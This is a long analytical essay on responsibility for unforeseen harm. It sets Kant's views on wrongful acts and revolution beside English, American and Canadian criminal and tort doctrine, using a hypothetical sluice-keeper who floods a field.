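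### Whether charging unforeseeable results is unjust

The obvious objection is that people cannot guide their actions by results that nobody could expect. Klampfer, in *Should We Consult Kant When Assessing Agent's Moral Responsibility for Harm?*, contrasts Kant's rule with the common ideas that people are more responsible for what they can control and for what they contribute to more directly. We usually hold someone less responsible for a harm if several accidents and other people's decisions came between her act and the harm, but Kant considers only whether the act broke a duty.

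Kant's rule looks least plausible when a small wrong has enormous results. In November 1938 Herschel Grynszpan, a Jewish teenager, shot Ernst vom Rath, a German diplomat in Paris. The Nazi leadership used vom Rath's death as the pretext for the pogrom known as Kristallnacht. *Kant's Philosophy of Moral Luck* holds that the shooting was wrong. If so, Kant's rule seems to make Grynszpan responsible for the pogrom, which is absurd. The problem remains even if the Nazis would have found another pretext, because at least some of the pogrom's victims might have escaped a different one.

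The same paper suggests that when a consequence depends on other people's later decisions, the person who acted first should be held responsible for what they do only if he in some way intended it. Goebbels, who urged on the pogrom in a speech, would then be responsible for it, but Grynszpan would not. This is the right verdict on the historical case, but the same test seems to acquit Kant's own householder, who wanted to keep the murderer from finding his friend. A Kantian who accepts this change therefore has to give up the example that made the rule famous.

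Reath proposes a narrower limit, on which a bad result of breaking a duty counts against the agent only if keeping the duty would normally prevent results of that general kind. Paying debts on time normally keeps creditors solvent, so a creditor's bankruptcy counts against the debtor whose late payment caused it. If lightning kills the creditor on his way to collect the money, his death does not count, because paying debts does not normally prevent deaths of that kind. *Kant's Philosophy of Moral Luck* objects that it is hard to say what is normal, especially in a place like Nazi Germany, and that too flexible an idea of normality would make the limit ineffective.

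Hartman would instead limit responsibility to the foreseeable risks of the wrongful act. He admits that this is his own view, not Kant's, but argues that it suits Kant's theory, which already matches results to acts by holding agents responsible for only the bad results of wrongful acts. Death is a foreseeable risk of reckless driving, so a reckless driver who kills a pedestrian would still be responsible for more than one who encounters nobody.

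Kant's harsher rule has some merit because the wrongdoer could have avoided responsibility for all of these results by doing her duty, whereas the person who suffers from them usually had no similar way to protect himself. Varden says that a liar who tries to manage the encounter between the murderer and his victim risks misjudging it, and becomes responsible by taking that risk. If somebody has to bear the loss when things go wrong, it seems fairer for the wrongdoer to bear it than the victim.

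But this supports a duty to compensate much better than it supports punishment. If my creditor goes bankrupt because I paid ten pounds a day late, he may have some claim against me for his loss, but I hardly deserve prison. Kant nonetheless says that the liar must "pay the penalty" for unforeseen results. He may have had doubts, because in an unpublished note he says that the effects of a lie can be imputed only internally, which presumably means in conscience and not in law.

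Kant's rule is most plausible as an account of what a wrongdoer has to answer for and perhaps make good. Duff is more demanding than Kant on this point, because he thinks people have to answer even for damage that no reasonable care would have prevented, while Kant requires a breach of duty first. As a measure of blame or punishment, Kant's rule is unjust to people whose small wrongs turn out very badly. Most legal systems soften it by limiting responsibility for unforeseeable consequences.

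Klampfer also attacks the other half of the rule, which says that a person who does his duty is not responsible for any resulting harm, even harm he foresaw. He imagines innocent people who suffer because someone else was determined to do the right thing, and asks whether they are owed an apology or compensation. Kant would tell them to seek it from the murderer. Klampfer replies that the truthful householder knowingly gave the murderer what he needed, and can hardly deny having played a part. The objection is good when the duty is as doubtful as this one, because the householder also had a duty to help his friend, and Klampfer grants that a Kantian could hold him responsible for neglecting it. The objection is weaker when the duty is clear. For example, if I return your money on the day you asked for it and you use it to drink yourself to death, I may be sorry without owing your family anything.

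### The keeper's account

Suppose first that the river board has authority and that its order to keep the sluice shut binds the keeper. Opening the gate is then wrongful. Under Kant's rule, she is responsible for the flooded field and the surveyor's death, and she gets no credit for the farms she saved. If she had obeyed, she would not have been responsible for the dry farms, even though she could see the crops dying. The farmers would have to take their complaint to the board.

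Even if the board has no authority, she is still responsible for the death, because flooding her neighbour's field was wrong whether or not there was a board. Kant requires a wrongful act and a bad result, but the result need not have anything to do with what made the act wrong. The surveyor's family can therefore hold her responsible because she wronged somebody else. Under Reath's limit, they would have to show that the duty not to flood other people's land normally protects people as well as crops. That would not be difficult in general, but it might be in the case of a man in a culvert that everybody thought was empty.

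The board's authority determines whether the keeper is responsible for the surveyor's death only if nothing else was wrong with opening the gate. Suppose the neighbour has agreed to let his field flood, the board has set Tuesday as the day for opening sluices, and the keeper opens hers on Monday. The surveyor, whom nobody could have expected to be there, drowns. If the board has authority, she has broken a binding rule and is responsible for his death. If it has none, opening the gate on Monday was at least permitted. Kant's published rule does not cover merely permitted acts, but his unpublished notes say that they cannot be imputed, which would leave nobody responsible for the death. If opening the gate was a real sacrifice for the sake of the farms, it may have been meritorious, in which case she gets credit for the crops and is still not responsible for the death.

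It is odd that responsibility for the surveyor's death should depend on whether the board had a right to choose Tuesday. The harm is the same either way, and a rule about days of the week was never meant to keep him safe. In such cases, a limit like Reath's or Hartman's improves on Kant.

Under Kant's rule, foreseeability helps to settle whether the keeper did wrong, but it no longer matters once she has. If surveyors go into the culvert every spring, opening the gate without looking breaches her duty to take care, so it was never merely permitted. She is then responsible for the death even if the board is a fraud and the neighbour was delighted to have his field flooded.

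None of these variations depends on whether she accepts the board's authority. The order does not bind her if the board in fact lacks authority, but her rejecting that authority does not remove it. If she is wrong to reject it, she has broken a duty and is responsible for the consequences. The householder in Kant's essay is just as sincere in believing that he should lie to save his friend, yet Kant holds him responsible for the death "however good his intentions may be".

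Kant makes one concession to sincerity. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he grants that people can be mistaken about their duty, and says that nothing more can be required of someone who has acted according to his conscience, as far as guilt or innocence is concerned. That person must still do what he can to inform himself. Kant does not explain how this fits with his rule about results. Perhaps an honest keeper who had looked carefully into the board's claims could acquit herself in her own conscience, while a court would still hold her to the duty she actually had.

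### Kant's denial of a right to revolution

The important question is therefore whether the board's order binds the keeper, and Kant would say it does in more cases than she would accept. His reason, as Varden explains, is that without a public authority nobody has the standing to settle a dispute between two people about their rights, so they cannot deal with each other justly even if both mean well. Kant concludes that people have a duty to live under a common authority, and that others may force them to do so. He says that someone who prefers to remain outside does wrong "in the highest degree".

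Kant's main text on revolution is the first part of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, the *Doctrine of Right*, which W. Hastie translated in 1887 as *The Philosophy of Law*. Kant argues there that a people can have no right to resist the supreme lawmaker. Such a right would have to be part of public law, but a supreme law that allowed people to resist the supreme lawmaker would contradict itself by making that lawmaker subordinate to the people. A dispute between the people and the ruler would also need a judge, and if the people decided it, they would be judging their own case.

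Kant adds that subjects should not inquire into the origin of the supreme power in order to act on what they find. Most states began in conquest, so a subject who looked for an original contract would probably not find one. So if the keeper learns from the board's charter that its members appointed themselves, that is not a reason to disobey, at least when the board is part of a working legal order.

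Kant held that a people could not punish its ruler for anything he had done as ruler. He was horrified by the formal executions of Charles I and Louis XVI, which he thought worse than assassination because a court that condemns its own sovereign turns the overthrow of law into a principle. But by the same argument, he held that once a revolution has succeeded, the people must obey the new government, however unlawfully it began.

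Kant's argument against revolution closely resembles his argument about lying. He says that the householder who lies does no wrong to the murderer, who had no right to an answer, but wrongs mankind in general by undermining the trust on which contracts depend. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* he likewise says that a people does a tyrant no injustice by dethroning him, but that subjects still do wrong in the highest degree by seeking their rights in this way. Lo Re's *When others fail to comply*, which discusses revolution and lying together, describes Kant as committed to the idea that progress must happen "in principle and on principle".

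Kant allows subjects to complain of injustice, and in an essay of 1793 he calls the freedom to criticise the government in print the only protection of the people's rights. A parliament may refuse a ruler's demands, which Kant calls negative resistance. The sovereign may, and ought to, reform a bad constitution. An individual has to obey the authorities only in what does not conflict with inner morality, so the keeper should refuse if the board orders her to drown somebody. She may also publish a pamphlet about the dry farms, but her belief that the board is managing the river badly does not entitle her to open the gate.

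Varden finds a further limit in Kant's distinction between kinds of government. A republic has power, law and freedom, a despotism has power and law but no freedom, and what Kant calls barbarism has power alone. Varden argues that the Nazi regime was despotism at best and more probably barbarism, because it used its institutions to destroy the rights of people living under it. It was therefore not a public authority, so people who lied to its officers about the Jews in their attics broke no duty of truthfulness towards the state, and the regime had no right to punish them.

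On this reading, the keeper should pay more attention to what the board does than to how it began. If it posts its rules, applies them to everyone and lets people own their fields, its orders would still bind her despite its doubtful origin. But its orders bind nobody if it sends men with clubs to take water from whomever it dislikes. She might find it hard to judge a board that regularly favours its friends, which falls between these two cases, and Kant gives her little help with it.

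### Korsgaard's conscientious revolutionary

Kant was horrified by revolution, yet he admired the French Revolution. In *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), he wrote that it had aroused in its spectators a sympathy bordering on enthusiasm, and that this sympathy could only come from a moral disposition in the human race. Korsgaard starts from this puzzle in *Taking the Law into Our Own Hands* (1997). She accepts that nobody can have a right to revolution on Kant's theory, and asks whether a good person might still revolt.

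Korsgaard thinks that a person with the virtue of justice normally obeys the law even when she dislikes the result, because she cares about human rights, and people can enjoy their rights only under common laws and procedures. If she set the law aside whenever she thought she knew better, she would be imposing her private judgement on everyone else. But a government may use the institutions that exist to protect rights to violate them instead. Her concern for rights then no longer gives her a reason to support the law, and she may decide that she has to protect them herself, which Korsgaard describes as taking the law into her own hands.

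Korsgaard does not treat this as a right. Her revolutionary cannot say that the law permitted what she did, or that others had authorised her to speak for them. She has to act without the justification she would ordinarily demand of herself. If she succeeds, there will be a lawful order again, and people may come to see her as having acted for all of them, but if she fails, she will have attacked the only law there was without replacing it.

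This makes her very different from someone who thinks that an illegitimate government leaves her with nothing to answer for. If Kant is right that revolution is always wrong, his rule about results applies to her in full. She answers for the deaths of the soldiers who defend the palace, and also for the deaths of a family in a fire that nobody could have predicted when the fighting began. She cannot offset these deaths with the good the new constitution does, since Kant gives wrongdoers no credit for good results. Korsgaard's emphasis on success fits poorly with that part of the rule, because it means the outcome can count in the revolutionary's favour as well as against her.

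The rebel fares better under this rule if Varden is right and the government has become barbaric. Overthrowing it would then break no duty to obey, and might even be meritorious, so she could take credit for the peace that follows. But she would still have to avoid wronging anyone else. If she burns down a neighbour's barn as a signal and kills a man nobody knew was asleep inside, Kant would hold her responsible for his death, whatever good she has done for the country.

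## How the law treats foreseen and unforeseen harm

Kant would hold the sluice-keeper responsible for a death nobody could have expected, as long as opening the gate was wrong. Many courts once applied much the same rule. Judges and legislatures have since narrowed it, and today the keeper's legal position would depend mostly on what she foresaw or should have foreseen. The valley is in no particular country, so this section uses English and American law, with some important Canadian cases.

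### Degrees of fault

The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, completed the *Model Penal Code* in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, and many states have adopted parts of it. The Code defines four degrees of fault. Someone causes a result purposely if bringing it about is her conscious object, and knowingly if she is aware that her conduct is practically certain to cause it. She causes it recklessly if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and negligently if she should be aware of such a risk but is not. Recklessness and negligence both require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so ordinary carelessness is not enough.

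The keeper sent water to the farms purposely and flooded the field knowingly. Her fault for the harm to the surveyor depends on what she knew or should have known about people being in the culvert. If she remembered that surveyors might be down there and opened the gate anyway, she was reckless. If she didn't think of this but plainly should have, she was negligent. If nobody had been in the culvert for twenty years, she was neither reckless nor negligent.

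Prosecutors have to prove the required fault separately for each element of an offence. Under the Code's homicide sections, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Appendix*, killing someone purposely or knowingly is murder, killing recklessly is manslaughter, and killing negligently is negligent homicide. A reckless killing is murder instead if the recklessness shows extreme indifference to human life. Someone who causes a death without any of these kinds of fault has not committed criminal homicide.

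Prosecutors might try to apply the keeper's knowledge about the field to the harm to the surveyor. The Code allows this when the only difference is which person or property is harmed. For example, a man who shoots at his brother and kills his cousin is still a murderer. The Code also allows it when the harm is of the same kind and did not come about too remotely or accidentally. But drowning a man is a different kind of harm from flooding a crop. In *R v Pembliton* (1874), English judges similarly quashed a man's conviction for damaging a window because he had thrown a stone meaning to hit the people in front of it.

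Strict liability requires no fault for at least one element of an offence. The Code limits it almost entirely to "violations", minor offences punishable by a fine but not prison, and even then the defendant is liable only for a result that was a probable consequence of her conduct. English law uses it more freely. In *Alphacell v Woodward* (1972), leaves and brambles clogged a paper-maker's pumps, and its tanks overflowed into a river. The House of Lords, then England's highest court, upheld the company's conviction for causing pollution, although nobody had proved that it knew about the overflow or had been careless. If the river board's timetable were a strict liability law, the keeper could break it by honestly mistaking Monday for Tuesday.

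### Results foreseen as virtually certain

The keeper didn't want to flood the field, and she might say that she never intended to. The Model Penal Code avoids much of this argument by treating knowledge as a separate kind of fault. Murder in English law instead requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury, so English judges have had to decide whether a person can intend something she merely foresaw.

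The leading case is the House of Lords' *R v. Woollin* (1998). A father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing his skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that the father had not wanted to hurt the boy seriously. The trial judge told the jury that they could still find the necessary intention if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder. The Law Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. They held that if a defendant did not aim at death or serious injury, the jury may find that he intended such harm only if it was a virtually certain result of his actions, barring some unforeseen intervention, and he realised this. Lord Steyn thought that the "substantial risk" test blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and so between murder and manslaughter.

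In 1960 the House of Lords restored the murder conviction of a man who had driven off with a policeman clinging to his car, after a lower court had reduced it to manslaughter. The Lords treated him as having foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Parliament reversed that part of the decision in 1967, and since then juries in murder trials have had to decide what the defendant actually intended or foresaw. The rule in *Woollin* may allow some very bad people to avoid a murder conviction. Lord Steyn gave the example of a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team, a death the terrorist may not have foreseen as virtually certain. He was content with a manslaughter verdict in such a case because the judge can still impose a life sentence.

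Lord Steyn also wrote that a result foreseen as virtually certain "is an intended result", which suggests that a jury must find intention once it finds that the defendant had this foresight. The Court of Appeal read the case more cautiously in *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003). According to a summary of the evidence by LCCSA, a London solicitors' association, a group of youths had thrown a robbery victim off a bridge into a wide river after he said he could not swim. The court upheld the convictions. It held that foresight of a virtual certainty is evidence from which a jury may find intention, though it saw very little difference in practice between the two readings.

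On either reading, a jury could find that the keeper intended to flood the field. But she did not know the surveyor was there, so she could not have foreseen his death as virtually certain. Under English law, she did not murder him, however careless she was.

### The rule that a wrongdoer answers for everything

Medieval church lawyers had a harsher rule, usually called *versari in re illicita* ("to be engaged in an unlawful matter"). Anyone who did something unlawful was answerable for everything that followed from it. The lawyers developed the rule partly to decide which priests had to give up their duties after accidentally causing a death. Kant's rule about the results of wrongful acts closely resembles it.

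The English judge Edward Coke gave the best-known illustration of unforeseen harm in the seventeenth century. A poacher shoots at a deer in another man's park, and the arrow glances off and kills a boy hidden in a bush. Coke calls this murder because the shooting was unlawful, even though the poacher did not know the boy was there. If the owner of the park had fired the same shot at his own deer, the death would have been an accident.

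Later judges found it hard to accept that committing a felony made a person guilty of whatever harm followed. In the Irish case *R v Faulkner* (1877), a sailor went into a ship's hold to steal rum and lit a match. The rum caught fire and destroyed the ship. The prosecution argued that he was guilty of burning the ship because he was committing a felony when he started the fire. He was convicted, but the court quashed the conviction. The idea survived in the law of homicide as constructive liability, which makes a person guilty of a serious crime when a lesser crime she committed led to harm, even if she did not foresee it.

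The felony murder rule is the harshest modern form of liability for unforeseen harm. In its traditional version, a person who takes part in a felony that leads to a death is guilty of murder, even if he did not mean to kill anyone. England abolished the rule in 1957, but most American states still have some version of it. Many restrict it to listed felonies, such as robbery and arson, or to felonies that are dangerous in themselves, and some also require that the death was foreseeable. The Model Penal Code replaces the rule with a rebuttable presumption that someone who kills during certain felonies acted recklessly and with extreme indifference to human life. Few states have adopted this compromise.

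Several American courts have narrowed the rule further or attacked its penalties:

- The Michigan Supreme Court has required proof of malice since 1980, which means at least that the defendant wilfully disregarded the likelihood of causing death. That decision did not help people already in prison. In July 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan Supreme Court again limits life without parole* (2026), the court ruled for Edwin Langston, who had been serving life without parole since his conviction in 1976 for his part in a robbery.
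- In California, a 2018 statute restricted the liability of people who did not do the killing. At the Lectern's *Statutory change significantly limits the felony-murder rule, Supreme Court says* (2026) reports that under *People v. Morris*, decided in May, a person who wanted the victim dead must have helped with the lethal act itself, and not just with the felony.
- In March 2026 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that judges may not have to impose life without parole for every felony murder, whatever the defendant's culpability. Equal Justice Initiative's *Pennsylvania Strikes Down Mandatory Life Sentences for Felony Murder* (2026) quotes the court's objection to such sentences "absent an assessment of culpability". The ruling was not retroactive. CBS News' *Lifers ask Pa. Supreme Court to open pathway for resentencing* puts the number still serving the old sentence at more than 1,100,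 and the legislature missed the court's July deadline for a new law.

These courts have moved in different directions. In 2021, Colorado's legislature reduced the penalty for felony murder to between 16 and 48 years, but the state's highest court upheld the earlier life sentence of a robber whose accomplice had shot someone, according to State Court Report's *Colorado Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to ‘Felony-Murder’ Rule*.

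### Manslaughter by an unlawful and dangerous act

England kept a milder version of the maxim. A person commits manslaughter if her deliberate act is criminal and dangerous and causes a death. A failure to act is not enough, nor is a civil wrong such as ordinary trespass. The prosecution must prove every element of the crime, including any state of mind it requires. Under *R v Church* (1965), an act is dangerous if all sober and reasonable people would recognise that it puts somebody at risk of some physical harm, even if the harm is not serious.

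The defendant herself need not have recognised the risk. In *DPP v Newbury* (1976), two boys pushed a piece of paving stone off a bridge as a train approached and killed the guard. The House of Lords upheld their manslaughter convictions without asking what they had foreseen. The danger also need not be to the person who dies. In *Attorney General's Reference No 3 of 1994* (1997), a man stabbed his pregnant girlfriend, and their baby was born prematurely and died about four months later. The House of Lords held that this could not be murder but could be manslaughter, because stabbing the mother was plainly dangerous.

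The reasonable person in this test knows only what someone at the scene would know. In *R v Dawson* (1985), masked robbers threatened a petrol station attendant, who had a heart attack and died. The Court of Appeal quashed their manslaughter convictions, partly because an onlooker would not have known that the attendant had a diseased heart.

The crime can be technical. In a 2002 case, a man had injected a woman with insulin, and the Court of Appeal accepted an offence under the law on medicines as the basis for a manslaughter conviction, even though that offence required no fault. So breaking a river board rule might also be enough, if breaking it was a crime. But the prosecution would still fail if nobody could have seen any danger in opening the gate.

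Gardner defended constructive liability of this general kind in a 1994 article on offences against the person. He argued that someone who assaults another person changes her moral position, so that injuries that would otherwise have been bad luck count against her. Andrew Ashworth and other critics reply that people should be guilty only of harms that match what they intended or knowingly risked. Gardner's argument is fairly persuasive about assault, since anyone who hits someone has already shown a willingness to hurt him. It is much less persuasive about the poacher, whose crime was against the owner of the deer and had nothing to do with the boy.

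### Why Canada rejected murder without foresight

In February 1985, fifteen-year-old Roderick Martineau and his friend Patrick Tremblay set out to commit a robbery. Martineau had a pellet pistol and thought they were only going to break in and steal. Tremblay had a rifle and killed two people in a trailer. Canada's Criminal Code at the time treated a death during certain crimes as murder if the offender meant to cause bodily harm in order to commit the crime or escape, whether or not he knew anyone was likely to die.

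In *R. v. Martineau* (1990), the Supreme Court of Canada held that this rule violated the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The majority held that nobody may be convicted of murder without proof beyond reasonable doubt that he foresaw death, and that it was not enough that he ought to have known death was likely. Five of the seven judges joined the main opinion, one concurred separately, and Justice L'Heureux-Dubé dissented. She thought Parliament could treat a death as murder when the offender had chosen to commit a serious crime and to inflict bodily harm.

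The reasoning came from the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Vaillancourt* (1987), which had struck down a related rule about deaths caused by an accomplice during a robbery. Justice Lamer wrote that a murder conviction requires a matching state of mind because of the stigma and punishment it brings. The article *Vasil, Vaillancourt, and Martineau* notes that Parliament repealed the unconstitutional provisions in 2019.

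The Supreme Court of Canada did not extend this reasoning to every homicide. In *R. v. Creighton* (1993), a man had injected a companion with cocaine and she died. The court upheld the offence of unlawful-act manslaughter, which requires only that a reasonable person would have foreseen a risk of bodily harm that was more than trivial. Someone who kills through a dangerous crime is therefore guilty of a serious offence, but is a murderer only if they foresaw death. This seems a sensible compromise, because calling someone a murderer implies that they chose to kill, or at least chose to act knowing that death was likely.

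### From Re Polemis to The Wagon Mound

A civil court decides who should bear a loss, so one might expect it to give less weight to foresight, and for forty years English judges took roughly that view. In the Court of Appeal case *In re Polemis & Furness, Withy & Co* (1921), stevedores working for a ship's charterers were moving its cargo of benzine, a kind of petrol, when they carelessly knocked a plank into the hold. The plank struck a spark that ignited petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. The arbitrators found that nobody could reasonably have expected a spark, though a falling plank might well have done some damage. The charterers still had to pay for the whole ship, almost £200,000. Lord Justice Scrutton held that the person responsible for a negligent act must pay for the damage it directly causes, whether or not it is the kind of damage one would expect.

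Forty years later, the Privy Council in London rejected that rule in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), which lawyers call *The Wagon Mound (No 1)* after the ship. In October 1951 the ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and it drifted to a wharf about 600 feet away where men were welding. The wharf's manager stopped the work, made enquiries, and decided it was safe to continue. Two days after the spill, as the Privy Council recounts, molten metal fell onto cotton waste floating in the oil. The waste caught fire and ignited the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the defendants could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. They could have expected the oil to foul the slipways, which it did, but the wharf's owners made no claim for that.

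Under *Polemis*, the wharf's owners could recover for the fire only because the spill had also fouled their slipways, which made it negligent towards them. Viscount Simonds thought this neither logical nor just. If a careless act caused the same unforeseeable damage to two people, but only one of them also suffered trivial, foreseeable damage, *Polemis* would compensate that person for everything and the other for nothing. He concluded that a negligent person is liable only for damage of a kind that a reasonable person should have foreseen.

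Viscount Simonds's example is a strong objection to *Polemis*, though a defender of the old maxim could reply that both victims should be compensated. He therefore also needed his further point that it is unjust to make someone pay for a disaster because of a slight lapse. He called it "too harsh a rule" to hold someone liable for more than the probable consequences.

In a second case about the same fire, *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), the owners of two damaged ships won. They brought better evidence, and the Privy Council found that a competent ship's engineer would have realised there was a small risk of fire. In the first case, the wharf's owners had little reason to prove this, because it would have implied that their own welders had been careless too, which could have defeated their claim under the law at the time. A court's finding on foreseeability therefore depends partly on what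 the parties have reason to prove.

English judges have followed this Privy Council decision in negligence cases ever since, although such decisions do not strictly bind them. A defendant can be liable without foreseeing exactly how the damage will happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even if an explosion was not. Judges are stricter with some deliberate wrongdoers. Since *Smith New Court v Scrimgeour Vickers* (1996), a person who commits fraud has had to pay for all the loss that flows directly from it, foreseeable or not.

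A victim must also show that the defendant wronged him personally. In the American case *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railway staff pushed a man onto a moving train and dislodged his parcel, which contained fireworks. The explosion knocked over some scales further down the platform, which injured Helen Palsgraf. Judge Cardozo held that even if the staff had been careless towards the man with the parcel, she could not sue as "the vicarious beneficiary of a breach of duty to another". But under Kant's rule, the surveyor's family can hold the keeper responsible because she wronged her neighbour.

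### Taking the victim as one finds him

The thin skull rule survives from the older approach. If a defendant injures someone in a foreseeable way, she has to pay for the full extent of the injury, even if the victim was unusually fragile. In *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), a splash of molten metal burned a worker's lip. The burn set off cancer in tissue that was already prone to it, and he died three years later. His employers argued that after *The Wagon Mound* they were liable only for the burn. The judge held them liable for his death as well, because the burn was foreseeable and they had to take their victim as they found him.

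The rule that wrongdoers must take their victims as they find them can cover a victim's lack of money. The House of Lords applied it in *Lagden v O'Connor* (2003), where a driver could not afford to hire a replacement car without expensive credit. Criminal courts use the rule as well. In *R v Blaue* (1975), a man stabbed a young woman who then refused a blood transfusion because she was a Jehovah's Witness. The Court of Appeal upheld his manslaughter conviction and said that the rule covers a victim's beliefs.

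The kind of injury must be foreseeable but its extent need not be, and this difference is hard to explain in principle. The best defence of it is probably practical. Anyone who burns people must expect some of them to be sick or poor, and if defendants paid only for what an average person would have suffered, the most vulnerable victims would bear the rest of the loss themselves.

### Honoré's bet

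In *Responsibility and Luck* (1988), the legal philosopher Tony Honoré compared choosing how to act with placing a bet. People rarely control everything that determines how their choices turn out, yet others give them credit when things go well. The farmers will thank the keeper for saving their crops, even though a thunderstorm an hour later might have made her effort pointless. Honoré argued that if she accepts credit that depends partly on luck, it is fair to hold bad outcomes against her too. He called this outcome responsibility.

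Honoré thought it fair to hold people responsible for outcomes only if the practice applies impartially, lets people win as well as lose, and covers people who can choose well enough to come out ahead over time. He added that legal liability requires more than responsibility for an outcome, such as fault or an activity that carries a special risk. This makes his view less harsh than it first appears. It is also more even-handed than Kant's, which gives a wrongdoer no credit for good results.

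But the winnings and the losses differ in kind. The farmers owe the keeper thanks, but the law gives her no share of the crops she saved, whereas her neighbour can make her pay for every plant she drowned. Some people also lose much more than they win, and one terrible outcome can outweigh a lifetime of small successes. Stephen Perry, who has written at length about Honoré, ties responsibility for outcomes to the ability to foresee and avoid them. On that view, the keeper would not be responsible for the unforeseeable death.

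Honoré's argument is more convincing for losses that people can share or insure against. It might justify making reservoir operators pay for bursts that nobody could have prevented, but it could hardly justify imprisoning the keeper, because nobody has ever offered her a reward comparable to that punishment.

### The field and the surveyor

The neighbour has the easiest case because the keeper knew that the water would ruin his crops. No rule about foreseeability protects her, and an English court would probably order her to pay, whether it called the flood a trespass or a nuisance. Saving the farms would not excuse her from paying. In the Minnesota case *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a captain kept his ship tied to a dock during a violent storm. The court thought he had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay for damage to the dock.

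Saving the farms might be a defence to a criminal charge. Under England's Criminal Damage Act 1971, a person has a lawful excuse for damaging property to protect other property if she honestly believes that the other property needs immediate protection and that her means are reasonable. The Model Penal Code's defence of choosing the lesser evil is stricter, because the harm she avoids must actually be greater than the harm the law was meant to prevent, and the legislature must not have ruled the defence out. Flooding a few acres to save a whole row of farms might qualify. Several states also punish causing a catastrophe by flood. Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Causing or risking catastrophe* (2017) makes it a first-degree felony to do so intentionally or knowingly and a second-degree felony to do so recklessly, though flooding one field probably wouldn't count as a catastrophe.

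In the surveyor's case, the keeper's liability depends mostly on whether people were known to enter the culvert. If nobody had been there for twenty years, opening the gate was not dangerous in the sense that English manslaughter law requires, and the family's claim for damages would fail because no reasonable keeper would have expected anyone to drown. If surveyors went in every spring and people in the valley knew it, the family would probably win. The keeper might also be guilty of manslaughter, provided flooding the field was a crime.

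An English prosecutor could also charge her with gross negligence manslaughter. The prosecutor would have to prove a very bad breach of a duty of care and a serious and obvious risk of death that was reasonably foreseeable at the time, but not a separate crime. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes properly and so missed the condition that killed him. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction because the risk of death would have been obvious only if she had done the examination. The keeper could therefore be guilty if she knew about the spring visits, but probably not if she would have learned of the danger only by looking into the culvert.

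The table compares these results with those of a rule that has no foreseeability limit, assuming that it was unlawful to flood the field.

| Offence or claim | Nobody in the culvert for twenty years | Surveyors there every spring | No foreseeability limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's claim for his crops | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Crime of damaging the field | Guilty, unless saving the farms is a defence | The same | The same |
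| Murder of the surveyor | Not guilty | Not guilty in England | Guilty on Coke's view |
| Manslaughter or negligent homicide | Not guilty | Possibly guilty, depending on what she knew | Guilty |
| Family's claim for damages | Fails | Probably succeeds | Succeeds |

The keeper's opinion of the river board does not change any of these results. Purpose, knowledge and recklessness depend on what she thought the water would do, and negligence depends on what she should have thought. If she was right about the board's legal powers, or reasonably mistaken about them, that may matter to a separate charge of disobeying its order.

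Her contempt for the board could still affect her case by limiting what she knows. Suppose the board wrote to tell her that a surveyor would be in the culvert on Monday, and she burned the letter unopened because she never reads the board's letters. She was not reckless under the Model Penal Code unless she suspected what was in it, but she may well have been negligent. The family would probably win damages, since a reasonable keeper opens her post. On a charge of gross negligence manslaughter, however, she could cite *R v Rose* and argue, perhaps successfully, that she would have known of the danger only if she had read the letter.

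The limits on liability matter most when the keeper's only wrong is breaking a rule. Suppose the neighbour has agreed to the flood and the board has set it for Tuesday, but the keeper opens the gate on Monday and drowns a man nobody could have expected to be there. Under the old maxim, she would be answerable for his death if the board's rule was valid. A modern court would ask what the rule was for. In *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner had failed to put sheep in the pens that the law required, and a storm washed them overboard. The owner of the sheep lost his case because the law required pens to stop disease from spreading, not to protect sheep from storms.

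## Whether it matters if the agent is right about the rules

Suppose the sluice-keeper opens the gate on a Monday although the river board has ordered her to wait until Tuesday. The water harms nobody, but the board prosecutes her for disobedience. She might argue that the order is legally void because the board made it without a quorum. Or she might accept that the order is legally valid but argue that the board has no moral right to rule the valley. Courts often consider arguments about legal validity, but hardly ever arguments about legitimacy.

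### Boddington and the smoking ban

On 5 November 1994, Peter Boddington was smoking on a train to Brighton. The rail company had banned smoking on all its trains nearly two years earlier and put no-smoking stickers in the windows. When an official threatened to report him, Boddington told him to do as he liked. A magistrate fined him £10.

In *Boddington v. British Transport Police* (1998), Boddington appealed to the House of Lords, then the highest court, against his conviction for smoking on a train. A 1962 Act allowed the Railways Board to make byelaws "regulating" travel on its railways, and one byelaw made it an offence to smoke wherever a notice forbade it. Boddington argued that a power to regulate smoking did not include a power to ban it entirely, so the rail company had no right to put notices in every carriage. The lower court had refused to consider this argument because it thought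 he should have brought separate proceedings for judicial review, in which a court can quash an official decision.

The Law Lords held that he could raise the argument at his trial. Lord Irvine imagined one court convicting a man of breaking a byelaw and another quashing the byelaw the next day. He thought that punishing the man would be inconsistent with the rule of law. He also noted that someone travelling on the line for the first time would have had no sensible opportunity to challenge the notices before being charged. A person who thinks a byelaw invalid may therefore ignore it, wait for the prosecution and argue the point then. He has to prove it invalid on the balance of probabilities, and he risks being wrong.

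The decision also lets someone in the keeper's position argue that a byelaw is invalid for lack of a quorum. In 1993 judges had said that defendants could object to a byelaw's content but not to the procedure by which it was made, and a quorum is a matter of procedure. The Lords held that a defendant may rely on either kind of defect. *Collateral challenge defended or no smoke without fine*, a 1998 note in the Cambridge Law Journal, calls the ruling a "strong affirmation" of the defendant's right to argue invalidity.

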